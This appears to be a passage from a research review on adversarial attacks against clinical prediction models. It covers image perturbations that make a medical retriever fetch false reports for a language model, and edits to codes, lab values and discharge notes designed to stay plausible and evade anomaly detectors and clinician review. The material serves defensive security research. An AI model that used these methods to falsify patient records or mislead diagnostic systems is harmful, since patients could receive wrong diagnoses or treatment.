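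An attacker can also misuse a store that contains only true reports. In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) altered a patient's chest X-ray so that the retriever fetched reports about a disease the patient didn't have. The attack pulls the image towards those reports and away from the correct one by minimising

*loss = −log(F / (F + T))*

For each report, the attack computes exp(similarity / 0.07), where similarity measures how closely the report matches the image. *F* is the sum of these values over the misleading reports, and *T* is the value for the correct report. Suppose the correct report has a similarity of 0.3 and the only misleading report has a similarity of 0.2. Then *F* / (*F* + *T*) is about 0.19. If the attack swaps the two similarities, the fraction rises to about 0.81, and the retriever ranks the misleading report first.

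The researchers attacked 100 X-rays that the system had classified as normal and counted how often it then produced the false diagnosis. The result depended mostly on the retriever. When LLaVA-Med wrote pneumonia reports, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against the PMC-CLIP retriever, even when each pixel could change by only 2 on a scale of 255. Against MONET, success rose from 14 per cent at that limit to 87 per cent at a limit of 32, and against BiomedCLIP it rose from 48 to 93 per cent. Both answering models, LLaVA and LLaVA-Med, were small, with 7 billion parameters each. Half the reports in the store were also about pneumonia, so the retriever had many misleading ones to fetch.

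Medusa alters only the X-ray, but this also changes the text that the answering model receives. The retriever selects genuine, well-written reports that agree with the false reading, so comparing them with the image would reveal no conflict. Only information that the retriever didn't select, such as the patient's own temperature and white cell count, could still contradict the diagnosis.

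## What makes altered codes and measurements believable?

An altered table is believable if it could describe a real patient and nothing in it would prompt a clinician or a validation program to check it. Many attacks simply aim to keep the altered record numerically close to the original. The evidence on what else makes an altered table believable comes only from structured data, without notes or images. Some of it uses hospital records, and the rest uses data on bank customers, incomes, loans, criminal records and websites.

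### Why a small distance isn't enough

Suppose the invented patient is 1.60 metres tall and weighs 80 kilograms. Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so hers is 31.25. An attacker who lowers the BMI field to 29.9 changes it by only about 4 per cent and takes her below the usual obesity threshold of 30, but the record is now inconsistent because her height and weight still give 31.25. A larger edit that lowers her weight to 70 kilograms and her BMI to 27.3 would keep the three values consistent.

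The measured distance between an original record and an altered one also depends on the units. Raising creatinine from 0.9 to 1.9 mg/dL suggests kidney injury, while raising blood glucose from 90 to 91 mg/dL is clinically insignificant, yet both are changes of 1. Images avoid this problem because all pixels share one scale. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues argue in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) that the usual distance measures only make sense for tables when every field is a number on a common scale. Rescaling the fields helps with the units, but it doesn't make an altered BMI match the recorded height and weight.

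He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, propose looking at seven properties. They calculate four of them:

- how far the record moves
- how many fields change
- how much the change falls on fields that normally vary little
- how far the change departs from the way the fields normally vary together

The other three criteria require domain knowledge: whether fixed fields stay unchanged, whether each value is feasible, and whether related fields are still consistent with each other.

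For the departure from normal variation, they use the Mahalanobis distance,

*MD = √((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ)*

where *x* is the original record, *x′* is the altered one, and *V* is the covariance matrix, which describes how the fields vary together. Urea is another waste product that the kidneys clear, so it tends to rise with creatinine. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling, and a correlation of 0.9. One attack raises both by 1, and another raises creatinine by 1 and lowers urea by 1. The ordinary distance is 1.41 in both cases, but the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for the first attack and 4.47 for the second.

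This is an improvement, but correlations describe average relationships. They can penalise a BMI that moves in the opposite direction to weight without requiring the two to match exactly.

### The main constraints

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) define a valid record with explicit rules about which fields must stay fixed, the bounds and types of values, and the relations between fields. A record can obey every rule and still look very odd, so it must also be plausible under the data distribution, which is a softer condition.

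| Constraint | Clinical example | Edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | A compromised laboratory system can't change a date of birth | A 67-year-old becomes 40 |
| Valid types and ranges | Creatinine is a positive number | Creatinine of −0.2 mg/dL |
| Relations between fields | A day's lowest blood pressure can't exceed its highest | Lowest 85, highest 80 |
| Plausibility | Creatinine and urea usually rise together in kidney failure | Creatinine triples while urea halves |

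Which fields are fixed depends on the attacker. A billing department can add a diagnosis code but can't change laboratory results, and the reverse is true for the laboratory system. He and colleagues also count as fixed any field that nobody should change for ethical reasons, such as race. This rule is reasonable for researchers, but it wouldn't restrain an attacker with write access.

Attacks borrowed from image research easily break these constraints. He et al. ran one called DeepFool against a neural network, using 6,513 records from an income dataset. It changed the person's race in 10 per cent of the records, sex in 5 per cent and marital status in 17 per cent. Three other attacks didn't change these fields, but only because they couldn't alter categories as the software stored them. In a dataset about reoffending, DeepFool changed an 80-year-old's age to 18 but left the age group as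 "Greater than 45", a mismatch that a very simple program would catch.

Attacks ignore relations between fields more often than any other constraint. Simonetto and colleagues compare nine earlier attacks, counting closely related pairs as one. Eight handle categories correctly and five handle whole numbers, but only one enforces relations between fields. The 2025 review gives a somewhat better picture, with 13 of 53 studies respecting fixed fields, valid formats and relations together. These counts depend partly on definitions, because some attacks learn how fields correlate without enforcing any exact rule.

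### Unlikely values in a diabetes dataset

He and colleagues also attacked models that predict diabetes from eight measurements, using a dataset of 768 people. Against logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements, the five attacks succeeded in 75 to 78 per cent of cases. The model's accuracy was 77 per cent, which is close to the success rate that would result if the attacks reversed nearly every prediction, because reversing a wrong prediction makes it right. On average, the attacks changed more than seven of the eight measurements.

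The researchers examined two of the altered records under three of the attacks. All three attacks raised glucose from below 90 to above 135 mg/dL and BMI from about 30 to over 40. In one record, DeepFool raised the BMI to 59.85, and LowProFool, the only one of the five attacks designed for tables, raised it to 67.10. Both attacks also lowered that person's insulin below the reference range.

He and colleagues call these two BMI values unrealistic and the insulin value infeasible, but hospital patients often have values outside the normal reference range. A BMI of 67 is rare but does occur, and type 1 diabetes causes very low insulin. The invented patient's correct creatinine value, 2.6, is also abnormal. A program that rejected every abnormal value would reject a lot of genuine hospital data. The better clue in this case is the jump in BMI from 30 to 67, which only someone with an earlier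 record could see.

### How SurvAttack picks its codes

Diagnosis codes have no numerical distance between them, so an attacker needs another way to decide which edits are small. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues built one into SurvAttack, which targets survival models. These models estimate how long a patient will go before some event, in this case acute kidney injury, the invented patient's diagnosis. The data came from 77,809 patients at a university medical centre, with five visits and an average of 66 diagnosis and drug codes each. The attacker sees only the model's predictions.

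SurvAttack takes the codes it adds or substitutes from a medical ontology, a tree that groups related codes under a common parent. For each code *c* in the record, it lists the siblings, meaning the other codes with the same parent, and keeps a sibling *s* only if

*P(s | c) > 0.75*

so *s* must accompany *c* in more than three quarters of cases.

The ontology alone would allow an attacker to swap the codes for type 1 diabetes (250.01) and type 2 diabetes (250.00), because they are siblings under 250.0. But the two diseases have different causes, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues observe that they almost never occur together in the data, so this filter rejects the swap. Closed and open fractures of the neck of the femur are another pair of siblings that exclude each other.

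The attack then scores each possible removal or addition:

*score = ΔF · e^(λ · SI)*

ΔF is the change in the predicted time, and SI is the similarity between the records before and after the edit. A neural network encodes each record as a list of numbers, and SI is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. The constant λ sets the weight of similarity in the score. If λ were 10, an edit with ΔF = 0.8 and SI = 0.98 would score almost one and a half times as high as an edit with ΔF = 1.0 and SI = 0.92.

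SurvAttack tries edits from the highest score down and keeps those that move the prediction toward the target. When it removes a code, it also tries replacing it with a sibling code. It stops when the prediction reaches the target or when any further edit would bring the similarity to the original record below 0.90.

The researchers measured the damage with the concordance index, which is the share of patient pairs that the model ranks correctly, counting only pairs where it is clear who developed kidney injury first. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a model that gets every pair backwards scores 0. The test set had 3,549 patients, of whom 565 developed kidney injury during the study.

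| Survival model | Before attack | Random edits | SurvAttack on all patients | SurvAttack on the 565 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The attack reversed almost the whole ranking. Altering 16 per cent of the patients caused most of the reversal, because every usable pair includes at least one patient who developed kidney injury. This is a worst case, since the attack uses the patients' true outcomes to decide whose predicted time to raise and whose to lower, and few attackers would know those outcomes in advance.

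Every run had some realism constraint. The closest to an unconstrained run was a version that ignored similarity when ordering the edits but kept the 0.90 limit. It did slightly worse against three models and much worse against N-MTLR, where the index fell only to 0.30. Preferring similar edits helped the attacker, probably because it delayed reaching the limit.

### What the similarity score misses

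The code SurvAttack added most often was 410 (heart attack), which appeared in 12.4 per cent of attacks. A doctor who saw this code would expect the record to include blood tests, heart tracings and new prescriptions too. The attack can add the code and still score at least 0.90 for similarity.

One reason may be that the researchers first trained the encoder to predict survival, so it represents two records as similar if they matter in similar ways for that task. A difference that is obvious to a doctor but doesn't help predict survival could have little effect on the score.

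The co-occurrence filter has a different weakness. If most patients with code A also have code B, adding B to a record with A is unsurprising, but replacing A with B may not be, because B might rarely appear without A. In one example from the paper, SurvAttack replaced the drug code N05CA (barbiturates) with N05CD (benzodiazepines). Both are sedatives, but a doctor wouldn't treat them as interchangeable.

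Small edits can also add up. In the researchers' case study, the attack made 11 changes to a record with 44 codes, and the similarity was still 0.96.

### Learning the rules from the data

Someone who doesn't know the rules that a table's data follow can try to extract them from examples. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) do this with a method from database research. Their three datasets cover phishing websites, bank marketing and incomes, so none is medical.

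CaFA looks for denial constraints, which are lists of conditions that can't all be true together:

*not (condition 1 and condition 2 and …)*

Each condition compares a field in one record with the same field in another record. Suppose a stored record lists 70 as both the lowest and highest blood pressure a patient had that day. A rule could forbid any record with a lowest pressure above 70 and a highest pressure below 70. This covers only part of the general rule that the lowest can't exceed the highest, and CaFA would need many such rules to approximate it. An exact formula like the one for BMI would be even harder to approximate.

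CaFA works in three stages. It first mines the rules, allowing each a violation rate of up to 1 per cent so that a few bad records don't eliminate a useful rule. It then follows the gradient to change the prediction, scaling each step to the field's range, rounding whole numbers and keeping categories valid. One version also freezes the least useful fields one at a time, so that fewer fields change. Finally, a logic solver frees as few of the altered record's fields as it can, up to half of them, and looks for new values that satisfy every rule.

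These are the results for the version that freezes fields, against a standard neural network:

| Dataset | Wrong prediction, no projection (%) | Wrong prediction and all rules met, no projection (%) | Wrong prediction and all rules met, with projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 94.0 | 47.4 | 58.5 |
| Bank marketing | 78.1 | 16.0 | 27.3 |
| Incomes | 87.5 | 20.4 | 32.4 |

Counting altered records that break the rules makes the attack look far more successful than it is. On the bank data, 78 per cent of the altered records misled the model, but only 16 per cent did so while obeying the rules. Projection, which moves a record back within the rules, recovers some of the difference, but it can also restore the correct prediction.

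### How good are mined rules?

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their rules on the bank data by counting how many genuine records satisfied all the rules and how many deliberately broken records the rules rejected. They made the broken records by violating four relations that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

| Number of rules | Genuine records accepted (%) | Broken records rejected (%) |
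|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1 | 7.1 |
| 5,000 | 88.3 | 75.1 |
| 3.5 million | 14.4 | 100.0 |

The chosen set of 5,000 rules gave the best balance, but it still missed a quarter of the broken records and rejected nearly 12 per cent of the genuine ones. A hospital that screened its records with a similar set would have a similar false alarm rate, and unusual patients would probably account for many of the alarms.

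The choice of rules also affects how often an attack succeeds. As the rule set for the bank data improved, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78 to about 30 per cent. A success rate for "realistic" attacks therefore means little unless the reader knows how strict the rules were.

The researchers then tried to build real web pages from their altered records, starting from 11 phishing sites, and succeeded for up to about 55 per cent of the sites. Adding the mined rules worked no better than only limiting the number of fields changed, because the rules had missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links. Clinical tables also have many subtle relations. Eleven sites is a small sample, but the result is the most direct evidence that a record can satisfy the mined rules and still be impossible.

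### Enforcing relations that someone wrote down

The alternative is to have people write the rules. The Constrained Adaptive Attack takes a list of known relations and enforces them in two ways. The first is a penalty in the quantity that the attack maximises:

*L = loss − sum of penalties*

A penalty is zero when the record satisfies a rule and grows with the size of the violation. For example, if the lowest blood pressure can't exceed the highest, a lowest value of 85 and a highest of 80 could give a penalty of 5. After each change, a repair step also recalculates any field that a formula determines from other fields, so a new weight would produce a new BMI. If this gradient attack fails, an evolutionary search generates many variants and keeps the best.

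One of the four datasets is medical and describes 91,713 intensive-care patients, with 186 fields and 30 relations between those fields. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only the records of patients who had died, trying to make the model predict survival. The table gives the model's accuracy on these patients, and any altered record that broke a rule counted as a failed attack.

| Model | Before attack (%) | Earlier gradient attack with penalties (%) | Constrained Adaptive Attack (%) |
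|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 45.9 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 60.9 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 50.3 |
| STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 63.8 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 5.3 |

The earlier attack had almost no effect, mostly because its search was weak rather than because the relations protect the model. The newer attack obeyed the same relations and did much more damage. The choice of model also matters a lot, since TabNet's accuracy fell almost to zero while STG lost only about 14 points.

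Simonetto and colleagues didn't run the full attack without constraints, so it is unknown how much, if at all, obeying the relations weakens it. They did test the gradient part of the attack without the repair step, which made almost no difference on the intensive-care data. On loan applications, TabNet's accuracy was 30.4 per cent without repair and 6.3 per cent with it, so the attack was stronger when it repaired records as it went.

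Rules of this kind don't keep the altered record close to the patient's real condition. When the researchers allowed changes ten times as large, the altered records still satisfied every rule, but accuracy on the intensive-care data fell below 9 per cent for all five models. A believable edit generally has to be small as well as valid.

### Relations without a known formula

Some clinical fields are calculated from others, but the table doesn't contain everything the calculation needs. Severity scores in intensive care, for example, draw on measurements that may be missing from the dataset. Using the same intensive-care data, Itzhakev and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four dependent fields to predict its value from the rest of the record. Whenever the attack changes a record, these models supply new values for the dependent fields.

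Two of the four fields are the day's lowest and highest blood pressure from a sensor in the artery. Separate models estimate them, and the method does not guarantee that the lowest stays below the highest, so a predicted value can be typical and still break this rule.

The researchers judged the altered records with anomaly detectors, which learn what ordinary records look like and flag those that differ. They trained one detector on patients who died and one on patients who survived. If an attack makes the model predict survival, the altered record has to look normal among survivors, which is a stricter test than looking normal among patients in general.

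Two attacks that repeatedly query the model, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, each succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. The better detector flagged 95 to 97 per cent of the records altered by the boundary attack, but only 20 to 30 per cent of those altered by HopSkipJump, and it wrongly flagged 3 to 4 per cent of unaltered records. HopSkipJump needed about 120,000 queries per record, which a hospital should be able to notice. Attacks prepared on a substitute model needed only one query. When the fields for these attacks were chosen by importance, the detectors flagged fewer than 30 per cent of the altered records, but the attacks succeeded only 16 to 49 per cent of the time.

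An anomaly detector measures how unusual a record is, so it can flag the real record of a very sick patient with a rare disease. It can also miss a plain contradiction if each value is common enough on its own.

### Clinicians' judgement

Asking clinicians is the obvious way to find out whether they would notice an altered record. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues describe their edits as clinically meaningful but report no evaluation by clinicians. They support the description with the ontology, the co-occurrence filter and the similarity score, all of which are also parts of the attack. He and colleagues judged feasibility from published ranges. Itzhakev and colleagues had a domain expert decide which fields an attacker could edit, but that decision concerns access more than believability.

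Simonetto and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had checked the earlier measures of imperceptibility for tabular data against human assessments or against each other. They used ordinary distance because it was the most established measure. A useful test would mix altered records with genuine ones, ask clinicians to pick out the altered ones, and compare their choices with the imperceptibility scores. The test would also need to give clinicians a realistic amount of time, since a doctor on a ward round reads a list of codes much less carefully than a participant who knows some of them are false.

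## What must still agree when only one part of a record changes?

An altered discharge summary has to be believable by itself and fit the laboratory values, codes and prescriptions that the attacker couldn't change. The second requirement is called cross-modal consistency, which means that the modalities agree about the same patient. A fluent, medically sensible summary can still fail this requirement if it fits some other patient better than this one.

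The condition can be added to the formal definition of a single-modality attack. The attacker still looks for the altered modality *xᵢ′* that raises the model's loss most, but may only use alterations for which

*c(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) ≤ τ*

Here *x₋ᵢ* is the unaltered rest of the record, *c* counts the disagreements between it and the altered part, and τ is the number a reviewer would let pass. τ can't be zero in practice because genuine records also contain discrepancies. The hard part is deciding what counts as a disagreement, since a note and a table seldom contain the same words or numbers.

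Most of the evidence on this comes from notes paired with structured data, but nearly all of it describes ordinary records that nobody attacked.

### Five kinds of link between a note and a table

*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for comparing intensive-care notes with tables. Earlier work had mostly checked whether a number or an event in the note also appears in a table. The benchmark adds interpretations of measurements, relations between events, and changes over time. A fifth kind of link is between a value and the other values used to compute it. BMI is the usual example within a table, but this link also connects notes to tables when a doctor writes a total or a ratio in a note.

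| Link | Example in a note | Test against the structured data |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact recorded twice | "White cell count 20.0" | The laboratory table has 20.0 for that date, flagged as abnormal |
| A value computed from others | "Creatinine has nearly tripled" | Last value divided by first: 2.6 / 0.9 = 2.9 |
| An interpretation of measurements | "Hypotensive on arrival" | A systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg around the time of arrival |
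| A relation between events | "Antibiotic changed because of the sputum culture" | The culture shows resistance to the old drug, and the new prescription starts after the result |
| A change over time | "No fever on days 3 to 5, fever on day 6" | Every temperature on days 3 to 5 is below 38 °C, and at least one on day 6 is not |

Most of these tests need a time window or a cut-off, and people can disagree about both. For "anaemia on admission", Kwon and colleagues' annotators look for a low haemoglobin value between the day before admission and the day after. A common cut-off for low blood pressure is 90 mmHg, but a doctor might reasonably call 105 hypotensive in someone whose pressure is usually 170.

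A short phrase can also contain several claims. "Chem-7" is a standard panel of seven blood tests, including creatinine, and the annotators check each test separately. An attacker who added "Chem-7 normal" to the invented patient's summary would contradict her creatinine values without mentioning her kidneys.

Agreement between two fields means little when one was derived from the other. Coders read the discharge summary to assign diagnosis codes, so if someone altered the summary beforehand, the codes would probably match the false version. Kwon and colleagues compare the list headed "Discharge Diagnoses" only with the coded diagnoses and procedures, because hospitals typically write that list for insurance claims. A false diagnosis in the list could pass this comparison even if the measurements contradicted it. The creatinine series is better evidence because the machine that produces it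 doesn't use the note.

### Edits to the invented patient's record

The invented patient's summary reads, "Dehydration complicated by acute kidney injury. Ibuprofen and lisinopril stopped on day 3. Repeat kidney function within a week." Her creatinine values are 0.9, 1.4, 2.1 and 2.6 mg/dL. Each row of the table changes only the summary or only the creatinine series.

| Edit | Result when compared with the rest of the record |
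|---|---|
| Reword the summary: "Volume depletion with AKI. Ibuprofen and lisinopril discontinued on day 3. Recheck renal function within 7 days." | Everything agrees |
| Delete "complicated by acute kidney injury" | No false statement, but the summary no longer explains the code N17.9 or the rise in creatinine |
| Replace that phrase with "Kidney function stayed normal" | Contradicts the creatinine values and N17.9 |
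| Change the last creatinine value from 2.6 to 1.6 | Everything agrees |
| Change the last three creatinine values to 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 | Contradicts the summary and N17.9 |
| Add "Lives alone and has missed several appointments" | Nothing to compare it with |
| Add "Father died of kidney failure at 50" | Nothing to compare it with |

Deleting a diagnosis from the summary is harder to catch than hiding it with a false statement. Every sentence left in the summary is true, so a reviewer who checks each one against the tables will find no error. Kwon and colleagues' annotators check notes in this direction. To catch the deletion, a reviewer has to start from the tables and check whether the summary accounts for what they contain.

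That reverse check produces many false alarms if doctors often leave coded diagnoses out of their notes. Seinen, Kors and colleagues measured this in the records of 1.8 million Dutch general-practice patients in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* (2025). Of the coded conditions, 75 per cent had a similar term somewhere in the text of the patient's record, but only 55 per cent had one in the text of the same visit. A diagnosis missing from the notes is therefore ordinary in that setting. It should be more suspicious in a hospital discharge summary, which is meant to list what happened. The summary here also still mentions two stopped drugs and a requested kidney test, without giving a reason for them. An attacker could delete those sentences too, but the stop dates would remain in the medication list.

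*The single creatinine value* passes because "acute kidney injury" is a loose description. The third value is already 2.3 times the baseline, which is enough for the diagnosis, so the last value can be almost anything. Changing it to 1.6 makes the patient look as if she was recovering when she went home, when her kidneys were still getting worse. That could matter a lot to a model that predicts readmission. An attacker could also change the last two values to 1.4, which leaves a much milder injury, just above the threshold of 1.5 times the baseline (1.4 / 0.9 = 1.56). The code N17.9 wouldn't reveal this edit either, because it doesn't specify severity. Including "creatinine 2.6 at discharge" in the summary would have exposed both edits.

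*The social and family history* has no counterpart in this patient's structured data. Codes exist for living alone and for a family history of kidney disease, but hospitals seldom use them. According to *Large-scale identification of social and behavioral determinants of health from clinical notes*, MIMIC-III contains only 17 of the 44 available codes for social circumstances, and only five categories apply to six or more patients. At Nantes University Hospital, Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues (2025), in *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, found at least one social factor in the notes of 95.8 per cent of patients and in the diagnosis codes of 2.8 per cent. The first figure would be lower for hospital notes in general, because the researchers chose notes that had a social history section, and only 32,666 of 206,973 candidates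 did. A US comparison, *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, found a similar gap. A rule-based program found social information in 225 of 226 samples, while the specific codes matched at most 14 visits, even over a twelve-month window.

Kwon and colleagues leave family history out of their benchmark because the tables don't store it. General practices record it more often. *Family history recording in UK general practice* found some family history in 69.4 per cent of patients' records, but details such as the age at which a relative fell ill were often missing. An attacker could invent a missing detail without contradicting anything in the record.

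These additions might still conflict with other documents. If a nurse wrote on day 2 that the patient's husband visits every evening and will drive her home, "lives alone" in the summary becomes doubtful. A compromised dictation service could alter the summary without having access to the nurse's note. A check that only compares different modalities would miss this conflict because both documents are text.

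### Additions that are merely unsupported

A hedged diagnosis falls between a statement that the rest of the record contradicts and one that cannot be checked against it. "Possible early heart failure" is compatible with nearly any set of measurements, because a doctor may consider a diagnosis and then rule it out.

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested what happens to such statements. They were concerned that AI documentation tools, rather than attackers, might add diagnoses that no clinician was considering. For 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, they had a language model rewrite a passage of a note, then made a second version that also mentioned an unconfirmed diagnosis absent from the record. Another model read each version with the rest of the notes and wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary.

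The main reading model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6 per cent of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main disease, and in 16.1 per cent when it does not. The difference could be due to chance, so there is little sign that the model used the rest of the record to judge whether the diagnosis was likely. When it repeated the diagnosis, it nearly always kept the hedge. Standard quality scores for the summaries didn't reveal the additions.

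Even the label "unsupported" was uncertain. The researchers had picked diagnoses that were missing from the record, but when a clinician reviewed 24 of the additions, only 14 seemed truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a statement's absence from the tables is weak evidence against it. In Kwon and colleagues' benchmark, too, nearly half of the mismatches in genuine notes were statements with no matching record in the tables.

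### Shared information and information found only once

A false statement is easiest to catch when another modality contains the same information, but a modality that only repeats the others adds little to a prediction. Hospitals add notes to a model largely for information that the tables lack, and nobody can check that information against the tables.

Information theory gives a way to write this down. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) splits the information that two modalities carry about an outcome *Y* into four parts:

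*I(notes, tables; Y) = R + U_notes + U_tables + S*

*R* is redundant information, which both modalities carry. Each *U* is information unique to one modality. *S* is synergy, which appears only when a model uses both modalities together. For example, the meaning of a creatinine of 2.6 depends on whether the note gives the patient's usual value as 0.9 or 2.5.

Suppose that, for predicting readmission, the notes carry 0.25 bits of information and the tables carry 0.20, with 0.15 bits redundant between them. The notes then have 0.10 unique bits and the tables 0.05. If synergy adds 0.02, the total is 0.32 bits. Adding the notes to a model that already has the tables gains 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12 bits, which is the notes' unique information plus the synergy (*U_notes* + *S*). The redundant 0.15 bits add nothing to the prediction because the tables already supply them, but they are the most useful part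 for checking whether the notes and tables agree.

*R* is only a rough guide to how much a reviewer can check. A note that calls a patient frail and a table that shows a low blood protein level may both predict death, so they share information about the outcome, but a frail patient can have normal protein without contradiction. A patient's height may appear in both places and be easy to check without predicting the outcome. The quantities are also hard to estimate. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which applies the same formula to text and time series, first has to sort both into a small number of clusters, which discards much of the detail.

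Counting matched facts is more direct. Seinen and colleagues used software to extract clinical terms from the Dutch notes, then used a model to measure how similar in meaning each term was to each coded entry. They set the threshold for a match by judging 1,764 pairs by hand.

| Share with a similar counterpart in the other modality | Whole patient record (%) | Single visit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All coded entries, found in text | 42 | 25 |
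| All terms in text, found in coded data | 13 | 7 |
| Coded conditions, found in text | 75 | 55 |
| Conditions in text, found in coded data | 36 | 22 |

About seven in eight terms in the notes had no counterpart in the coded data, and in visits for depression the figure was 19 in 20. An attacker who edits a note can therefore change many details that the codes don't cover. Someone adding a false diagnosis code more often has to keep it consistent with the text.

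Two entries count as a match if they concern similar things, even if one gives a different value or dates from another year, so these figures don't measure agreement. The researchers also left out negated terms such as "no fever". Both choices make the overlap look more useful for checking than it is. But the method would probably miss many interpretive links, such as between "anaemia" and a haemoglobin value, so a clinician could check more than 13 per cent. Intensive-care patients have far more measurements than patients in general practice, so the overlap may be quite different between the two settings.

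Information found only in notes improves predictions, though not always. In *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes*, Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2023) trained 84 models on the same Dutch database. Combining text with structured data worked better than using either alone in two of the four tasks, predicting hospital readmission and end-of-life conversations. Adding text made no significant difference in predicting worsening asthma or death from chronic lung disease. The systematic review *Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models* also found that the combination generally helps. In *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), adding physicians' notes improved the area under the curve by about 2.3 per cent for predicting death and 3.0 per cent for readmission. The paper attributes the larger gain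 to the notes' information on behaviour and discharge circumstances, which structured data rarely capture.

Notes help a lot in predicting readmission, and much of that help seems to come from statements like "lives alone". If the invented patient's model ignored everything it couldn't cross-check, it would be harder to mislead but less accurate for honest patients.

The extent of the conflict depends on which data a reviewer has. The words "oncology", "tumour" and "vascular surgeon" were among the best predictors of readmission in the Dutch notes. A general practice may have no coded entry for a hospital appointment, but the hospital does. If more sources were connected, a reviewer could check some information that now appears only once, and the model could keep using it.

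Some models already separate the information that parts of a record share from the information specific to each part. *DrFuse* (2024) takes a patient's time series and chest X-ray, learns a shared and a distinct representation for each, and trains the shared ones to resemble each other. It was designed to handle missing X-rays, not attacks. A hospital could compare the shared representations to look for tampering, but would miss an edit that affected only the distinct part.

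### Rewording, contradiction and a different patient

A published success rate can combine three situations in which the model is at fault to different degrees.

If rewording a note changes a model's output but not the facts, the model has failed. Comparing the note with other modalities can't detect this failure because they still agree. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, measured how often wording matters. They rewrote patient descriptions to change or remove gender, or to make the tone more emotional or more uncertain. Doctors and five language models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

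When the doctors' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite, their average accuracy barely changed, but the models lost between 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B). All five models are now old. Gourabathina and colleagues also warn that an unchanged yes-or-no decision doesn't prove that two descriptions are clinically equivalent. For instance, an uncertain tone may make the symptom itself less certain.

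Plain paraphrase seems to do less harm. When Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci had one model paraphrase copied notes, another model's summaries of the record were no worse than with the original copies. But both studies measure the average effect of rewrites that nobody optimised, while an attacker can try hundreds of wordings and keep the most damaging one.

The false note claims that the invented patient's kidney function stayed normal, but her creatinine values contradict it. The model has enough evidence to detect the conflict, so following the note without a warning is a failure. It is less clear what the model should predict instead. A laboratory can mix up two patients' samples, so the contradiction alone doesn't show whether the note or the creatinine values are wrong. A sensible system would report the conflict and leave the decision to someone who can repeat the blood test.

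In a coherent falsification, the altered record is internally consistent but describes a different patient. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients with records like the invented patient's return within thirty days, and that the figure is 45 per cent among those who also live alone and miss appointments. If someone adds to her summary that she lives alone and misses appointments, a perfectly calibrated model should raise its estimate from 0.30 to 0.45. The new estimate is correct for the altered record but wrong for the real woman, who lives with her husband.

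Improving the model cannot fix a false statement in the summary that a patient lives alone. Training the model to ignore such statements would worsen its predictions for patients who do live alone. Finding the error requires information from outside the record, such as a log of who edited the summary or an answer from the patient.

A coherently falsified record fits awkwardly with the usual definition of an adversarial example, in which the correct answer stays the same because the patient hasn't changed. The definition works well for photographs because a person can look at the altered image and still see what it shows, but a reader of a falsified record can't see the real patient. Research on malware faced a related problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) requires that the altered object keep its original meaning, which automated tests verify,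 and separately that it look plausible to an analyst. A reworded note meets both conditions, while a coherent falsification is plausible but has a new meaning. A test can run altered software to see whether it still does the same thing, but there is no such test for a medical record, because its meaning depends on the patient, whom a test of the file can't examine.

Some published attacks probably count coherent falsifications as successes. In the attack on a medical questionnaire, Liu scaled every answer to between −1 and 1 and allowed changes of up to 2.0, enough to move an answer from one end of its range to the other. Liu described the largest changes as significant but still medically plausible changes in a patient's condition. If the model then predicts that the person will die within four years, it may have correctly judged the answers of a sicker person.

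### What existing clinical attacks enforce

None of the attacks on clinical notes or codes discussed so far requires the altered part to agree with an unaltered modality. Wang and colleagues limit their attacks on discharge summaries only by the share of words changed. They assume that the modalities contain duplicate information, but the structured data in their experiment consist of 90 vital signs and laboratory measurements from the last 120 hours of the stay, with no prescriptions or diagnosis codes. If Text-FGM changed "ibuprofen stopped" to "ibuprofen resumed", no field in the structured data would directly contradict the altered note.

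Itzhakev and colleagues and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues place stricter conditions on structured data, but these apply only within the table, and neither team compares the altered data with a note. The attack on glucose sensors comes closest to a cross-modal condition because its attacker takes other measurements into account, but those are structured data too.

Zuo and colleagues deliberately pair images with reports that contradict them. In another part of their attack, they use an image generator to produce chest X-rays that fit a written description, such as one of no acute abnormality. An attacker could use the same generator to make an image that matches a false report, but would then be altering both the image and the text.

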